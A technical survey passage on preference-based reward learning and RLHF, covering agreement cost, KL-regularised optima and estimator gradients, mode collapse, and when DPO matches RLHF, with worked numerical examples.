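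Richer features do not resolve disagreement between people. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) splits a reward model's excess loss, which is how much worse its predictions are than the true preference probabilities, into two parts. The *embedding loss* arises when the features fail to distinguish responses that people treat differently. The *agreement cost* arises when no single score can reproduce the preferences that the features do capture.

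In the earlier cycle, where each response beats the next two-thirds of the time, the excess loss can be all agreement cost or all embedding loss, depending on the features. The three log-odds add up to 3 ln 2, or about 2.1, but reward differences around a cycle always add up to zero. If the features distinguish all three responses, the best reward predicts 50% for every pair, and the excess loss of 0.057 per pair is entirely agreement cost. If A and C have the same features, the best predictions and the excess loss don't change, but the loss is entirely embedding loss.

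In experiments with synthetic data, jokes, types of sushi and chatbot answers, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose as the features became more detailed. Their sum was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail, and Dong and colleagues conclude that both very coarse and very rich features can be suboptimal. This intermediate optimum must come from limited data, imperfect fitting or the bounds that their theorem places on the reward. The cycles alone cannot produce it, because richer features can reproduce any reward that coarser ones can, so with unlimited data and an unrestricted score, the lowest achievable loss never rises as features become richer.

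### Anchors and preference strength

Other kinds of data can supply some of the missing information. Siththaranjan and colleagues train reward models to predict a distribution of scores for each response, which can show where annotators disagree. But pairwise comparisons do not determine such a distribution. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* that multiplying every mean and standard deviation by the same number leaves all the preference probabilities unchanged.

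Their remedy is to add two absolute judgements of each response: whether it clears a low bar and whether it clears a high bar. If opinions are normally distributed, the two pass rates determine their mean and standard deviation. For example, with the bars at 0 and 1, a response that 84% of people pass at the low bar and 50% at the high bar has a mean and standard deviation of 1. If only 69% pass it at the low bar and 50% still pass it at the high bar, the mean is still 1 but the standard deviation is 2.

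Since the bars are the same for every prompt, these labels also determine the constant for each prompt, provided that people apply the same standard throughout. Fang and colleagues obtained their labels from other reward models and language models acting as judges. Their method improved results on four datasets. However, a reward model trained only on comparisons within prompts has its own arbitrary constants, so applying bars to its scores determines the constants without making them correct. Asking people to compare answers to different prompts would connect the graph directly.

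Data on the strength of preferences can help identify the scale. Khorasani and colleagues study a model that subtracts a known margin for strength from each reward difference and divides the result by the prompt's noise scale. If the resulting scores are known, the scale can be identified unless numbers can be assigned to the responses so that every margin is the difference between two of them. For example, margins of 1 for A over B, 1 for B over C and 2 for A over C match the numbers 2, 1 and 0, so the scale stays unknown. If the last margin is 3, no such numbers exist and the scale can be identified. A prompt with a single pair never identifies the scale, because one margin can always be written as such a difference. For these prompts, their method predicts the scale with a network trained on all prompts together, so the information again comes from the model's assumptions.

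*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Metz et al., 2025) infers the strength of a preference from indirect signs, such as how quickly the annotator chose. If someone strongly prefers A to C and only slightly prefers A to B, then B is probably better than C. Because some people choose faster than others, the method ranks comparisons by speed only within groups, such as one annotator's answers. In tests with simulated response times, it matched ordinary Bradley-Terry training while using 61% to 83% as much data. Ranking comparisons from different prompts by strength can show which reward differences are larger, but each difference is between two responses to the same prompt, so the constant for each prompt remains unknown.

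## Does training reach the KL-regularised optimum?

The KL-regularised objective has a known best policy, the Gibbs policy, whether the reward comes from human comparisons or from a program that checks answers. The first section gave its formula, and the second derived it one token at a time. Deriving it for whole responses shows what remains true when a network cannot represent it.

For a prompt x, let Z(x) be the reference policy's average of exp(r/β) over all responses. The Gibbs policy is

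**π\*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)**

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r = β log Z + β log(π\*/π_ref). Substitute this for the reward in the objective, where E averages over prompts and over the policy's own responses:

J(π) = E[r − β log(π/π_ref)] = E[β log Z + β log(π\*/π_ref) − β log(π/π_ref)]

The π_ref terms cancel, which leaves two averages over prompts:

**J(π) = E[β log Z(x)] − β E[KL(π ‖ π\*)]**

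The first average does not depend on the policy. The second is zero only if the policy matches π\* on every prompt, so π\* is the unique optimum. The proof requires a positive β and a reward with an upper limit.

### What a network keeps and what it loses

The first section used this identity to rank the policies that a network can represent. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, states that, as a consequence, the best policy in any class is the one with the smallest KL divergence from π\*. Lambert, in *Lecture 10* of a course on post-training, derives the version averaged over prompts and notes that it holds only when the objective includes the penalty.

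Researchers call KL(π ‖ π\*), with the trained policy first, the *reverse* KL, and KL(π\* ‖ π) the *forward* KL. Reverse KL weights each response by the trained policy's probability, so it heavily penalises the policy for producing responses that π\* avoids, but penalises it much less for leaving out responses that π\* would produce.

The KL-regularised optimum has a closed form, but no general formula gives the closest policy that a network can represent, so training has to search for that policy.

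A network's best compromise between prompts also depends on how often each one occurs, whereas the Gibbs policy for a prompt is the same however common it is. In the first section's yes-or-no example, the network must use the same probability of "yes" for both prompts. With a 50/50 reference and β = 0.5, the Gibbs policy says "yes" 88% of the time on prompt A and 23% on prompt B. The best shared probability is 60% if the prompts are equally common, but 40% if A makes up only a quarter of them. Changing the mix of training prompts therefore changes the policy that training aims for, even with the same reward, reference and β.

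### Three responses and one parameter

Gradient training may also miss the best policy that the network can represent. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, and β is 0.1.

| Response | Reference probability | Reward | Gibbs probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 1 | 0.770 |
| B | 0.3 | 0 | 0.0001 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.230 |

The policy has a single parameter θ. The policy multiplies A's reference probability by e^θ and C's by e^(−θ), leaves B's unchanged, and rescales the results to sum to 1. The Gibbs policy favours both A and C over B, which this policy can't do for any θ.

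| Policy | Average reward | KL from reference | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gibbs policy | 0.93 | 1.35 | 0.796 |
| Best value of θ (almost always A) | 1.00 | 2.30 | 0.770 |
| Reference (θ = 0) | 0.52 | 0 | 0.520 |
| Where training ends (almost always C) | 0.70 | 0.51 | 0.649 |

Training starts at the reference, where the gradient of J is −0.06, so small steps lower θ. C is already common, and making it more common raises J more at first than making A more common. J then rises until the policy almost always produces C. To reach A, training would have to pass through θ ≈ 0.6, where J is only about 0.50. An algorithm that only moves uphill from the reference therefore never reaches the best value of θ.

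### Estimating the divergence

Computing the exact divergence would require a sum over every possible response, so training programs estimate it from the responses they sample. Let ρ = π_ref(y)/π(y) for a sampled response y. The two most common estimators are

K1 = −log ρ

K3 = ρ − 1 − log ρ

Programs usually compute K1 and K3 for each token and add up the results. The average of K1 under the policy is the KL divergence by definition. K3 has the same average, because K3 = K1 + ρ − 1 and the average of ρ under the policy is Σ π(y) × π_ref(y)/π(y) = Σ π_ref(y) = 1. Many developers prefer K3 because it is never negative and usually varies less between samples.

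Two estimators with the same average can still affect training differently, because training uses their gradients. The average of an estimator K is Σ π(y)K(y), and changing the parameters changes both factors:

∇ Σ πK = Σ π∇K + Σ K∇π

A program that adds K to the loss and differentiates it computes only the first sum, because it treats the sampled responses as fixed. If the program instead subtracts K from the reward, it treats each reward as a constant and so computes only the second sum.

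For K1, ∇K1 = ∇log π = ∇π/π. The first sum is therefore Σ ∇π = ∇ Σ π = ∇1 = 0, because probabilities add to 1. Whatever the value of β, K1 in the loss applies no penalty on average and only adds noise. The second sum is then the whole gradient, so K1 in the reward is correct.

For K3, the first sum is the gradient of the forward divergence KL(π_ref ‖ π). It also pulls the policy towards the reference, but with a different strength. The second sum is the correct gradient minus the first sum.

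The table shows these gradients for a prompt with two responses. The reference gives each a probability of 0.5, and the policy gives the first a probability of p. A positive number means the penalty pulls p back towards 0.5.

| p | K1 in reward (correct) | K1 in loss | K3 in loss | K3 in reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.201 | 0 | 0.202 | −0.001 |
| 0.9 | 2.20 | 0 | 4.44 | −2.25 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 0 | 49.5 | −44.9 |

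Putting K3 in the loss gives an almost correct gradient when the policy is near the reference, but one that is far too strong when it is far away. Putting K3 in the reward pushes the policy away from the reference, because K3 is largest for responses the policy has made rare, and subtracting it from their reward makes them rarer still. Using K3 in both places gives two terms that sum to the correct gradient.

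Using K3 in the loss also changes the optimum. In the first section's example, with rewards of 1 and 0 and β = 0.5, the new optimum gives the better response a probability of 81% instead of 88%. For sequences of tokens, Tang and Munos (2025) show in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* that the K3 term's gradient is not the gradient of a standard divergence between whole responses. This is because the prefixes come from the trained policy, and the loss doesn't account for how an early token affects the divergence of later ones.

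### What the errors do in training

Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. When β was 0.001, putting K3 in the loss led to similar rewards to using a correct gradient, at the same divergence from the reference. Putting K1 in the loss led to lower rewards at a given divergence, as expected from a penalty that has no effect.

The errors mattered more when the policy started far from the reference. In another experiment, Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one by minimising the reverse KL. Training with K3 in the loss made little progress. A correct gradient for each token reduced the divergence, and gradients that also accounted for each token's effect on later tokens reduced it faster.

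*A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) compared all four configurations by training Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on MATH, with β between 0.05 and 1.

| Configuration | Average gradient | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| K1 in reward | Correct | Stable, with the best test scores of the four |
| K1 in loss | Zero | Often unstable; otherwise similar to no penalty |
| K3 in reward | Wrong | Partial or complete collapse at every β |
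| K3 in loss | Wrong | Stable, with lower scores than K1 in reward |

Stable training therefore does not require an unbiased gradient. Using K3 in the loss gives a biased gradient that still pulls the policy towards the reference. With K1 in the loss there is no systematic pull, and the noise destabilised Llama at three of the four values of β.

At β = 0.05, K1 in the reward beat K3 in the loss with both models. The average gain was 6% on mathematics and 19% on college science questions with Qwen, and 16% and 4% with Llama. Shah and colleagues recommend unbiased gradients as the default. In a shorter test, K3 in both the reward and the loss also beat K3 in the loss alone, which supports their view that the gradient matters more than the choice of estimator. But K3 in the loss can impose a much stronger penalty at the same β, and stronger penalties lowered scores in these experiments, so some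 of the gap may come from the strength of the penalty rather than its bias. Tang and Munos avoided this problem by comparing rewards at equal divergence, and found little difference when the divergence was small.

Shah and colleagues also trained on responses from copies of the policy that were several updates old, as large training systems often do to save time. All four configurations are biased in that setting, but K1 in the reward and K3 in the loss kept training stable where it was unstable without a penalty.

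The *DeepSeek-V3.2* report (2025) describes a correction to K3 in the loss, which multiplies each token's K3 by GRPO's ratio of the token's new probability to its old one. This ratio starts at 1 but has a nonzero gradient, so differentiating the product supplies the missing second sum, and the terms in ρ cancel. For a token 1,000 times less likely under the policy than under the reference, the size of the gradient's weight falls from 999 to log 1,000 ≈ 6.9. Zhang and colleagues, in *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning*, also identify and correct a missing ratio in GRPO's KL term. Both corrections work token by token, so they may still omit an early token's effect on later divergence.

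Diffusion language models, which do not write from left to right, can need a different estimator. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) computes the divergence for whole responses, and the exponential in K3 then makes training unstable. The paper instead uses K2, which is half the square of log ρ. K2 is a biased estimate of the divergence but has the correct gradient when used in the loss, whereas K3 is unbiased but has the wrong gradient.

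### An optimum that is already narrow

Even perfect training can produce a policy with little variety. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, compare the probabilities of two responses under the Gibbs policy. Z cancels, which leaves

π\*(y₁)/π\*(y₂) = [π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂)] × exp((r₁ − r₂)/β)

At β = 0.001, a common setting, a reward difference of 0.1 between two responses multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by e¹⁰⁰, or about 3 × 10⁴³. If their rewards are equal, the ratio is the same as under the reference policy for any β. For example, if the reference policy produces one correct solution 15 times as often as another with the same reward, the optimal policy does too.

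*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the optimum gives every response a positive probability if the reference does, and concludes that the penalty prevents collapse. The proof is correct, but it doesn't rule out collapse in practice, because a response with a probability of 10⁻⁴³ will almost certainly never be sampled.

GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B to answer with either 1 or 2, and rewarded both answers equally. Across several values of β, all but one of the runs with an ordinary penalty ended up giving only one of the answers, usually 1, which the original model already favoured. When rewards are equal, the Gibbs policy keeps the original model's ratio of 1s to 2s. This could explain a strong preference for 1, but not the runs that ended with only 2, so at least those runs did not reach the optimum.

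Their remedy changes the target by adding β log(π_ref(z)/π_ref(y)) to the reward of each good response y, where z is a good response that the reference produces often. In the example with a ratio of 15 and β = 0.1, this adds 0.1 × ln 15 ≈ 0.27 to the rarer solution's reward, and the optimum then gives both solutions the same probability. With this change, many runs on the number task produced 1 and 2 about equally often.

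A network that cannot represent the Gibbs policy may end up with much less variety than that policy has. Dymetman shows this in a problem small enough to compute exactly. Each response has three tokens from a vocabulary of three, and it is correct if the first token equals the last. Nine of the 27 responses are correct, and the reference policy produces a correct one about 35% of the time. At β = 0.1, the Gibbs policy is almost always correct and keeps the nine correct responses in the same proportions as the reference. The trained policy chose each token based only on the one before it, so its choice of the last token could not depend directly on the first. It put 97% of its probability on a single response, 000.

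When Dymetman let the policy see both earlier tokens, the policy could represent the target, but gradient training from the reference policy still collapsed at small β. Starting training from the solution for a moderate β greatly reduced the collapse.

When β is small, the penalty for such a collapse is also small. A policy that always gives the same response y has a divergence of −log π_ref(y) from the reference. The 200-token text in the second section had a probability of about 4 × 10⁻²⁰, so always producing it gives a divergence of about 45. At β = 0.001, the penalty is only 0.045. If that response is correct and earns a reward of 1, repeating it scores 0.955, more than a varied policy that is right 95% of the time.

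*The Choice of Divergence* (2026) attributes part of the loss of variety to reverse KL and argues for other divergences. Reverse KL does penalise a policy only weakly for dropping a response. Suppose the reference gives two responses a probability of 0.5 each. If a policy lowers the probability of one from 0.001 to 0.000001, the reverse KL stays at about 0.69, while the forward KL rises from 2.8 to 6.2. In the experiments in *ARMOR* (2026), raising β likewise reduced the reverse KL sharply but the forward KL much more slowly.

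Switching from a reverse to a forward KL penalty does not fully solve the problem. GX-Chen and colleagues show that a forward penalty also leaves equally rewarded responses in their original proportions, and that its optimum can be just as narrow. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) reports better results in mathematics with reverse KL, and suggests that forward KL kept the policy more random than was useful.

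### Which recipes still use the penalty?

Developers have treated the penalty in very different ways. The entries for the 2019 system, open-instruct, GLM-5, Kimi and TMax come from Lambert's lecture.

| Recipe | Penalty for leaving the reference policy |
|---|---|
| First RLHF on language models (2019) | In the reward, with β adjusted to hold a target divergence |
| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | K3 in the loss |
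| DeepSeek-V3.2 (2025) | K3 in the loss, corrected by the probability ratio |
| open-instruct, an open training library | In the loss, with β fixed at 0.05 |
| DAPO (2025) | None |
| GLM-5 (2026) | None |
| Recent Kimi models | None, and no reference policy |
| TMax, for agents that use a command line (2026) | None in the final version |

Shah and colleagues report that DAPO's developers dropped the KL penalty to allow more exploration and save memory. Lambert quotes GLM-5's developers as saying they dropped it "to accelerate RL improvement". TMax's developers, who include Lambert, found that a small penalty made collapses less severe but lowered the reward. *PrAg-PO* (2026) reports a similar trade-off in mathematics, where a penalty with β = 0.04 delayed the collapse of GRPO training but gave much lower accuracy.

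Lambert gives two reasons for the trend. First, verifiable rewards are harder to exploit than learned reward models, so protection against a wrong reward matters less. Second, training agents that take many turns becomes unstable when the policy drifts from the copy that generated the training data, so newer recipes limit that drift instead of drift from the original model. These limits keep each update small, but many small updates can still move the final policy far from the original model.

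Where a recipe keeps the penalty, the same β sets very different targets for different prompts. With right-or-wrong rewards, Dymetman shows that the Gibbs policy succeeds with probability

s e^(1/β) / (1 − s + s e^(1/β)),

where s is the reference's success rate. At β = 0.23, prompts with s = 50%, 10% and 0.1% have targets of about 99%, 90% and 7%. At β = 0.001, the target is practically 100% wherever the reference has any realistic chance of success.

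Without the penalty, β = 0 and the formula for π\* is undefined. Every policy that always earns the highest reward is optimal, whether it gives one correct response or thousands. As β shrinks towards zero, the Gibbs policy approaches the reference policy restricted to its correct responses. But training with β = 0 need not reach that policy, even with exact gradients and a separate adjustable parameter for every response.

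Suppose the reference model gives two correct responses probabilities of 40% and 20%, and a wrong one 40%. The limit of the Gibbs policy keeps the 2 to 1 ratio between the correct responses, giving them 67% and 33%. Gradient ascent on expected reward raises each correct response's parameter in proportion to its current probability, so the more common response gains faster. By the time 99% of responses are correct, the two have probabilities of 88% and 11%, a ratio of 8 to 1. With further training, the second response's probability approaches zero. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) likewise finds that the variety of responses keeps declining without a KL penalty. With the penalty, the model keeps some variety but is less accurate on the training problems.

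Even without a penalty, reinforcement learning has some tendency to stay near the original model. Lambert cites Shenfeld and colleagues (2026), who found that among policies that solve a new task, reinforcement learning favours those with a small KL divergence from the original model. But a small divergence does not guarantee variety. In the example, the policy with the 8-to-1 ratio has a divergence of 0.59 from the reference, compared with 0.46 for the closest policy with the same accuracy.

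## Is direct preference optimisation still equivalent to RLHF?

DPO starts from the rearranged Gibbs formula in the previous section, which gives the reward for which a known policy is best:

r(x, y) = β log(π\*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

Rafailov and colleagues, who introduced DPO in 2023, put this reward into the Bradley-Terry probability σ(r_w − r_l) that people prefer response w to response l. Both responses answer the same prompt, so β log Z cancels in the difference:

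**P(w beats l) = σ(β log(π\*(w)/π_ref(w)) − β log(π\*(l)/π_ref(l)))**

DPO replaces π\* with the trainable policy π and adjusts π to make the recorded choices as likely as possible. The loss for each comparison is minus the logarithm of the probability of the recorded choice. The quantity β log(π/π_ref) is the policy's *implicit reward*.

In the first section's example, the reference policy gives two responses a probability of 0.5 each, and β is 0.5. If people choose the first response 73% of the time, the DPO loss is lowest when the implicit rewards differ by 1. That happens when the policy gives the responses probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12. This is the Gibbs policy that maximises the RLHF objective.

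The two methods are guaranteed to reach the same policy under these conditions:

- The policy class contains the Gibbs policy for the true reward, as a tabular class always does, and RLHF's reward model can represent that reward.
- People choose as the Bradley-Terry model assumes.
- The comparisons connect all the responses to each prompt, so they determine the ratio between any two probabilities.
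- The data are plentiful enough for observed win rates to match the true ones, and training finds the exact optimum.

### Losing reward with perfect data

*Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows what can happen when the policy class is the only assumption that fails. Three responses A, B and C have rewards of 2, 3 and 1, and the reference gives each a probability of one third. The policy has one parameter, θ. It multiplies A's probability by e^θ and B's by e^(−θ), leaves C's unchanged, and rescales the probabilities to sum to one. A's implicit reward is then C's plus βθ, and B's is C's minus βθ, so no value of θ can put both A and B above C.

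There are unlimited comparisons, and they follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, but most are between A and C. A wins 73% of these, and the policy can match that rate only by raising θ, which makes B less likely. The table gives the results for β = 1.

| Policy | A (reward 2) | B (reward 3) | C (reward 1) | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 33% | 33% | 33% | 2.00 |
| DPO, with ten A–C comparisons for each A–B and each B–C | 47% | 21% | 32% | 1.90 |
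| DPO, with equal numbers of each comparison | 21% | 48% | 31% | 2.17 |
| RLHF with the true reward | 9% | 66% | 25% | 2.42 |

With the unbalanced data, DPO makes the best response less likely and lowers the average reward. RLHF with the true reward can't do this. The reference policy has an average reward of 2 and no KL penalty, so it scores 2 on the KL-regularised objective. The best policy scores at least 2, and its penalty is never negative, so its average reward must also be at least 2.

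The reference policy gives all three responses the same probability, so poor coverage is not the cause. Gopalan and colleagues conclude that broad coverage does not guarantee that DPO finds the best available policy.

They also prove that DPO behaves like the misspecified reward models in the section on preferences. It finds the implicit reward whose predictions are closest to the true preferences in KL divergence, weighted by how often each pair appears. If some policy in the class has the true reward as its implicit reward, the weights make no difference. Otherwise, changing which pairs annotators see can change the policy, even if nobody's preferences change.

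AuxDPO, the proposed remedy, adds extra variables to the loss. When β is large, the policy stays near the reference, and RLHF produces the same policy for many different rewards. In the example, θ raises the probability of A or B at the other's expense, so only the difference between their rewards matters. Adding the same number to both rewards, or any number to C's, has no effect on the policy. AuxDPO's extra variables absorb exactly these changes, including C's low reward, so θ can fit the difference between A and B whatever the mix of comparisons. At β = 1, AuxDPO gives B a probability of 51%, and the policy's average reward is 2.20. RLHF does better because the approximation behind AuxDPO is accurate only for larger β.

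In practice, AuxDPO trains two auxiliary numbers for each comparison and penalises values that would change the RLHF solution. Gopalan and colleagues tested it with Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. IPO and DPOP are other variants of DPO.

| Training data | Original model | DPO | IPO | DPOP | AuxDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
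| General preference data (UltraFeedback) | 25.4 | 27.1 | 31.7 | 32.6 | 39.3 |
| Other MMLU-Pro questions | 25.4 | 46.6 | 47.2 | 48.3 | 52.0 |

A separate test measured how often models scored the preferred response above the rejected one. AuxDPO beat DPO in all 12 combinations of model, benchmark and training data. These comparisons did not include RLHF, so they do not show whether AuxDPO came closer than DPO to the RLHF solution.

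The theory may not explain the gains either. The counterexample has fewer parameters than responses, but a language model has far more parameters than a preference dataset has responses. The model can probably fit every training pair, so a limited policy class would mainly affect how it generalises to other responses. Enforcing AuxDPO's constraint exactly in such a large model would also tend to force every auxiliary number to zero, which leaves ordinary DPO, so the gains probably depend on enforcing the constraint only loosely.

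### Which model is limited?

In the counterexample, RLHF had the advantage of using the true reward. If its reward model had the same restriction as the policy, A's score would have to be as far above C's as B's was below it. Fitting that model to the same unbalanced comparisons would put A 0.4 above C and B 0.4 below. The best policy for that reward is the DPO policy in the table, so RLHF would do just as badly.

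In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Song and colleagues (2026) work out which of RLHF and DPO performs better in each case, assuming unlimited data and exact optimisation. They judge policies by the KL-regularised objective with the true reward.

| | Reward model can represent the true reward | Reward model cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Policy can represent the optimum | Both methods reach the optimum | DPO reaches it, but RLHF may not |
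| Policy cannot | RLHF finds the best available policy, but DPO may not | Either can win |

In the last case, the two methods perform equally well if the reward model and the policy's implicit reward can represent exactly the same rewards. If one can represent more rewards than the other, either method can do better, as Shi and colleagues show with examples. A more expressive reward model therefore does not guarantee that RLHF does better.

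The same paper also covers online DPO, which collects new preference labels for responses from the current policy. When the reward model and the policy are limited in the same way, online DPO can beat both RLHF and ordinary DPO. When only the policy is limited, it cannot always match RLHF, even with a sampling scheme designed to bring its objective close to RLHF's.

The policy is more likely to be the limited one, because its task is harder. A reward model only has to score finished responses, but a policy's token probabilities have to reflect the value of every prefix. That value depends on everything the reference policy might write next, so even a simple reward can require a complicated policy.

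This difference can also make DPO need more data when both models are realisable. Shi and colleagues construct a task with two-token responses, in which only k of d features affect the first token's reward. With n comparisons, a reward model fitted by a method that looks for a few relevant features has a squared error of order k log d/n. DPO's error is at least of order d/n once n is large, because the value of the first token depends on all the features. If 10 of 1,000 features matter, k log d is about 69, compared with 1,000 for d.

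Their experiments used a GPT-2 model with 774 million parameters and treated an existing harmlessness model as the true reward. When they froze half of the policy's layers, RLHF with the true reward beat online DPO. When they instead trained only the last part of the reward model, online DPO beat RLHF. Both results match the table. In a further test with 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons, a separate reward model did better than DPO's implicit reward as the data became scarcer.

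### Why does online training still win?

Equally limited models tie because RLHF first learns a reward that is the implicit reward of some policy in the class, then looks for the best policy for that reward, which is the same policy. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) prove this in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* for any preference dataset when the objective rewards randomness instead of penalising departures from a reference policy. With a reference policy, their proof also requires the class to contain the policies that fit the data best.

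Another argument for training directly on the comparisons is that RLHF's reward model gets all its information about people's preferences from them. Its scores for new responses from the policy add no new human judgements, so direct training should, in principle, do at least as well.

The ICLR 2026 submission of *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* reports that offline DPO did worse than online DPO when Pythia models were trained to summarise posts, as measured by how often GPT-4o preferred each model's summaries to human-written ones. Both methods used the same starting model, human comparisons, loss and settings. The online version sampled 25 summaries per prompt, and a learned reward model, not people, picked the best and worst as a new training pair.

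| Training | 1.4B model | 2.8B model |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised training only | 26.2% | 30.5% |
| DPO | 49.7% | 54.9% |
| DPO, two passes over the data | 52.2% | not reported |
| Online DPO, starting from the supervised model | 56.1% | 60.8% |
| Online DPO, starting from the DPO model | 59.3% | 59.4% |

The cleanest comparison is between DPO and online DPO started from the supervised model, since both trained for the same number of steps from the same starting point. Online training gained about 6 points with each model.

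Swamy and colleagues tested several explanations for why online training helps. Nearly tripling the number of prompts made almost no difference, which suggests that online training doesn't help just by adding examples. Online training also still improved the DPO policy when all the training summaries came from one model, so its advantage doesn't seem to depend on reward models benefiting from more varied data than policies can use.

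The explanation that best fits their results is that judging a summary is easier than writing one. A reward model much smaller than the policy picked the best of several summaries about as well as one the same size as the policy. They also trained two kinds of reward model from the same starting model on the same data, and the one that gives each response a single score predicted held-out human choices better than the one that adds up a policy's token log-probabilities. If this explanation is right, the learned reward is simple, and RLHF searches only the policies that are optimal for simple rewards, whereas DPO searches all policies.

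This suggests that online training should lose its advantage on tasks where judging is as hard as writing. In one test, where the model had to write two-word summaries, online training raised the DPO policy's win rate only from 21.9% to 23.2%. In the other, the reward measured word overlap with a hidden human summary, so a perfect judge would need to know that summary and could copy it. Online training changed the overlap score from 0.354 to 0.352, while another pass of DPO raised it to 0.358.

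Both results support the explanation, although shortening the summaries also changes the task in many other ways. The experiments are consistent with the equivalence theorem because it requires the reward model and the implicit reward to cover the same functions. A single score for a whole response is a different kind of function from a sum of token log-probabilities, even when both use the same network.

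### Must the optimum rank preferred responses first?

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* that the two methods optimise the same objective if and only if the optimal RLHF policy gives the preferred response in every pair a higher probability than the rejected one.

The optimal policy does not always give the better response the higher probability. Suppose the reference policy gives a good response a probability of 5% and a bad one 95%, their rewards are 1 and 0, and β is 0.5. The optimal policy, which is the Gibbs policy, multiplies the odds of the good response by e², or about 7.4, which raises its probability only to 28%.

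DPO reaches the same policy as RLHF. If people prefer the good response 73% of the time, the loss is lowest when the implicit rewards differ by 1, which happens when the good response has a probability of 28%. The substitution behind DPO is an identity for every Gibbs policy, whichever response that policy makes more likely. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this in an appendix, where their formula for DPO's optimum is identical to their formula for RLHF's.

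The paper's proof that the condition is necessary starts from the Gibbs policy and shows that making the preferred response more likely lowers the DPO loss. But the calculation includes only labels that favour the preferred response. Under the Bradley-Terry model, 27% of the labels in this example favour the other response, and when those are included, any move away from the Gibbs policy raises the expected loss. If all the labels favoured the same response, the loss would keep falling as that response became more likely, whether or not the condition held. The proof therefore shows a problem with one-sided labels, not with how the optimal policy ranks the responses.

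The condition is still useful for deciding whether the shared optimum is a good target. Yang and colleagues found that 45.5% of the pairs in one dataset violated it, with Llama-3-8B-Instruct as the reference and β = 0.1. Length probably explains many of these violations. Every extra token lowers a response's probability, so a good long answer is often less likely than a bad short one. Log-probability differences between paired responses had a standard deviation of about 47, while the reward shifted them by only 0.2 on average.

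Constrained preference optimisation (CPO) adds a margin to the DPO loss, so that the policy has to favour preferred responses more strongly. It was tested on AlpacaEval 2, in which a language model compares answers with those of a baseline model. With an ordinary reference policy, CPO had a length-adjusted win rate of 26.6%, against 25.1% for DPO. In a second test, which used a different judge, the reference was deliberately made worse by training it on the rejected responses from 20% of the data. CPO then won 27.6% and DPO 17.2%. CPO therefore seems most valuable when the reference is poor, but it improves results by aiming for a different policy, not by restoring DPO's lost equivalence to RLHF.

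### One label per pair

Most preference datasets contain one-sided labels, because each pair usually has a single label. A larger difference in implicit reward then always lowers the loss, so there is no finite best fit, as with a reward model. According to Yang and colleagues, Fisch and colleagues showed in 2024 that this often leads to degenerate policies that give even the preferred responses almost no probability.

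This is possible because the loss depends only on the ratio between the two responses' probabilities. In the table, β is 0.1 and the third response is not in any comparison.

| Policy | Preferred | Rejected | Third response | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 45% | 45% | 10% | 0.69 |
| Sensible policy | 89% | 1% | 10% | 0.49 |
| Degenerate policy | 0.1% | 0.0000001% | 99.9% | 0.22 |

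The degenerate policy has the lowest loss although it almost never gives the preferred response. RLHF gives some protection against this if the developer keeps the reward model's scores finite, because its KL penalty applies to everything the policy writes, including the third response. The degenerate policy's ratio of 999 to 1 between the third and the preferred response would be optimal only if the reward model scored the third response about 0.84 higher. A reward model can be wrong by that much, but DPO's loss does not depend on how much probability the third response gets.

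Training can lower the probability of preferred responses long before it reaches such an extreme. Gopalan and colleagues cite Razin and colleagues (2024), who show that even a single gradient step on the DPO loss can have this effect, called *likelihood displacement*. Shared parameters are one possible cause. Suppose three responses start out equally likely. The preferred one contains one apology, the rejected one two, and the third none. If the policy can only learn how readily to apologise, it must apologise less to favour the preferred response over the rejected one. With β = 1 and a 73% preference, the probability of the preferred response falls from 33% to 24%, while the rejected one falls to 9% and the third rises to 67%.

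In Gopalan and colleagues' counterexample, the best response becomes less likely and a worse one becomes more likely, even at the exact minimum of the loss with unlimited data, so neither more comparisons of the same kind nor a better optimiser would fix the problem.

But a preferred response can also lose probability for a good reason. In the same example, A wins 73% of its comparisons with C, but an unrestricted Gibbs policy with β = 1 still lowers A's probability from 33% to 24% because B is better than A. A developer who sees the likelihood of preferred responses fall therefore has to check which responses have become more likely.

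### Token-level rewards inside the policy

Rafailov and colleagues applied the Gibbs formula to individual tokens in a second paper, *From r to Q\** (2024), and Shi and colleagues restate the result. With the second section's notation, in which V(s) is the optimal value of prefix s, it becomes

**β log(π\*(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)) = V(sa) − V(s)**

The optimal policy's log-ratio for a token therefore measures how much that token changes the value. In the two-token example from the second section, a first x raises the value by about 0.06. The next token then raises it by 0.28 if it is x or lowers it by 0.72 if it is y.

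The token rewards of each response add up to its final reward minus the value of the prompt, so they are a potential-based shaping of the final reward. The reference policy and β, as well as people's preferences, affect how the credit is divided among tokens.

Even when a policy has not reached the RLHF optimum, its log-ratios in plain text are the correct token-level credit for its own implicit reward. Their usefulness for estimating the true reward depends on how close the two rewards are.

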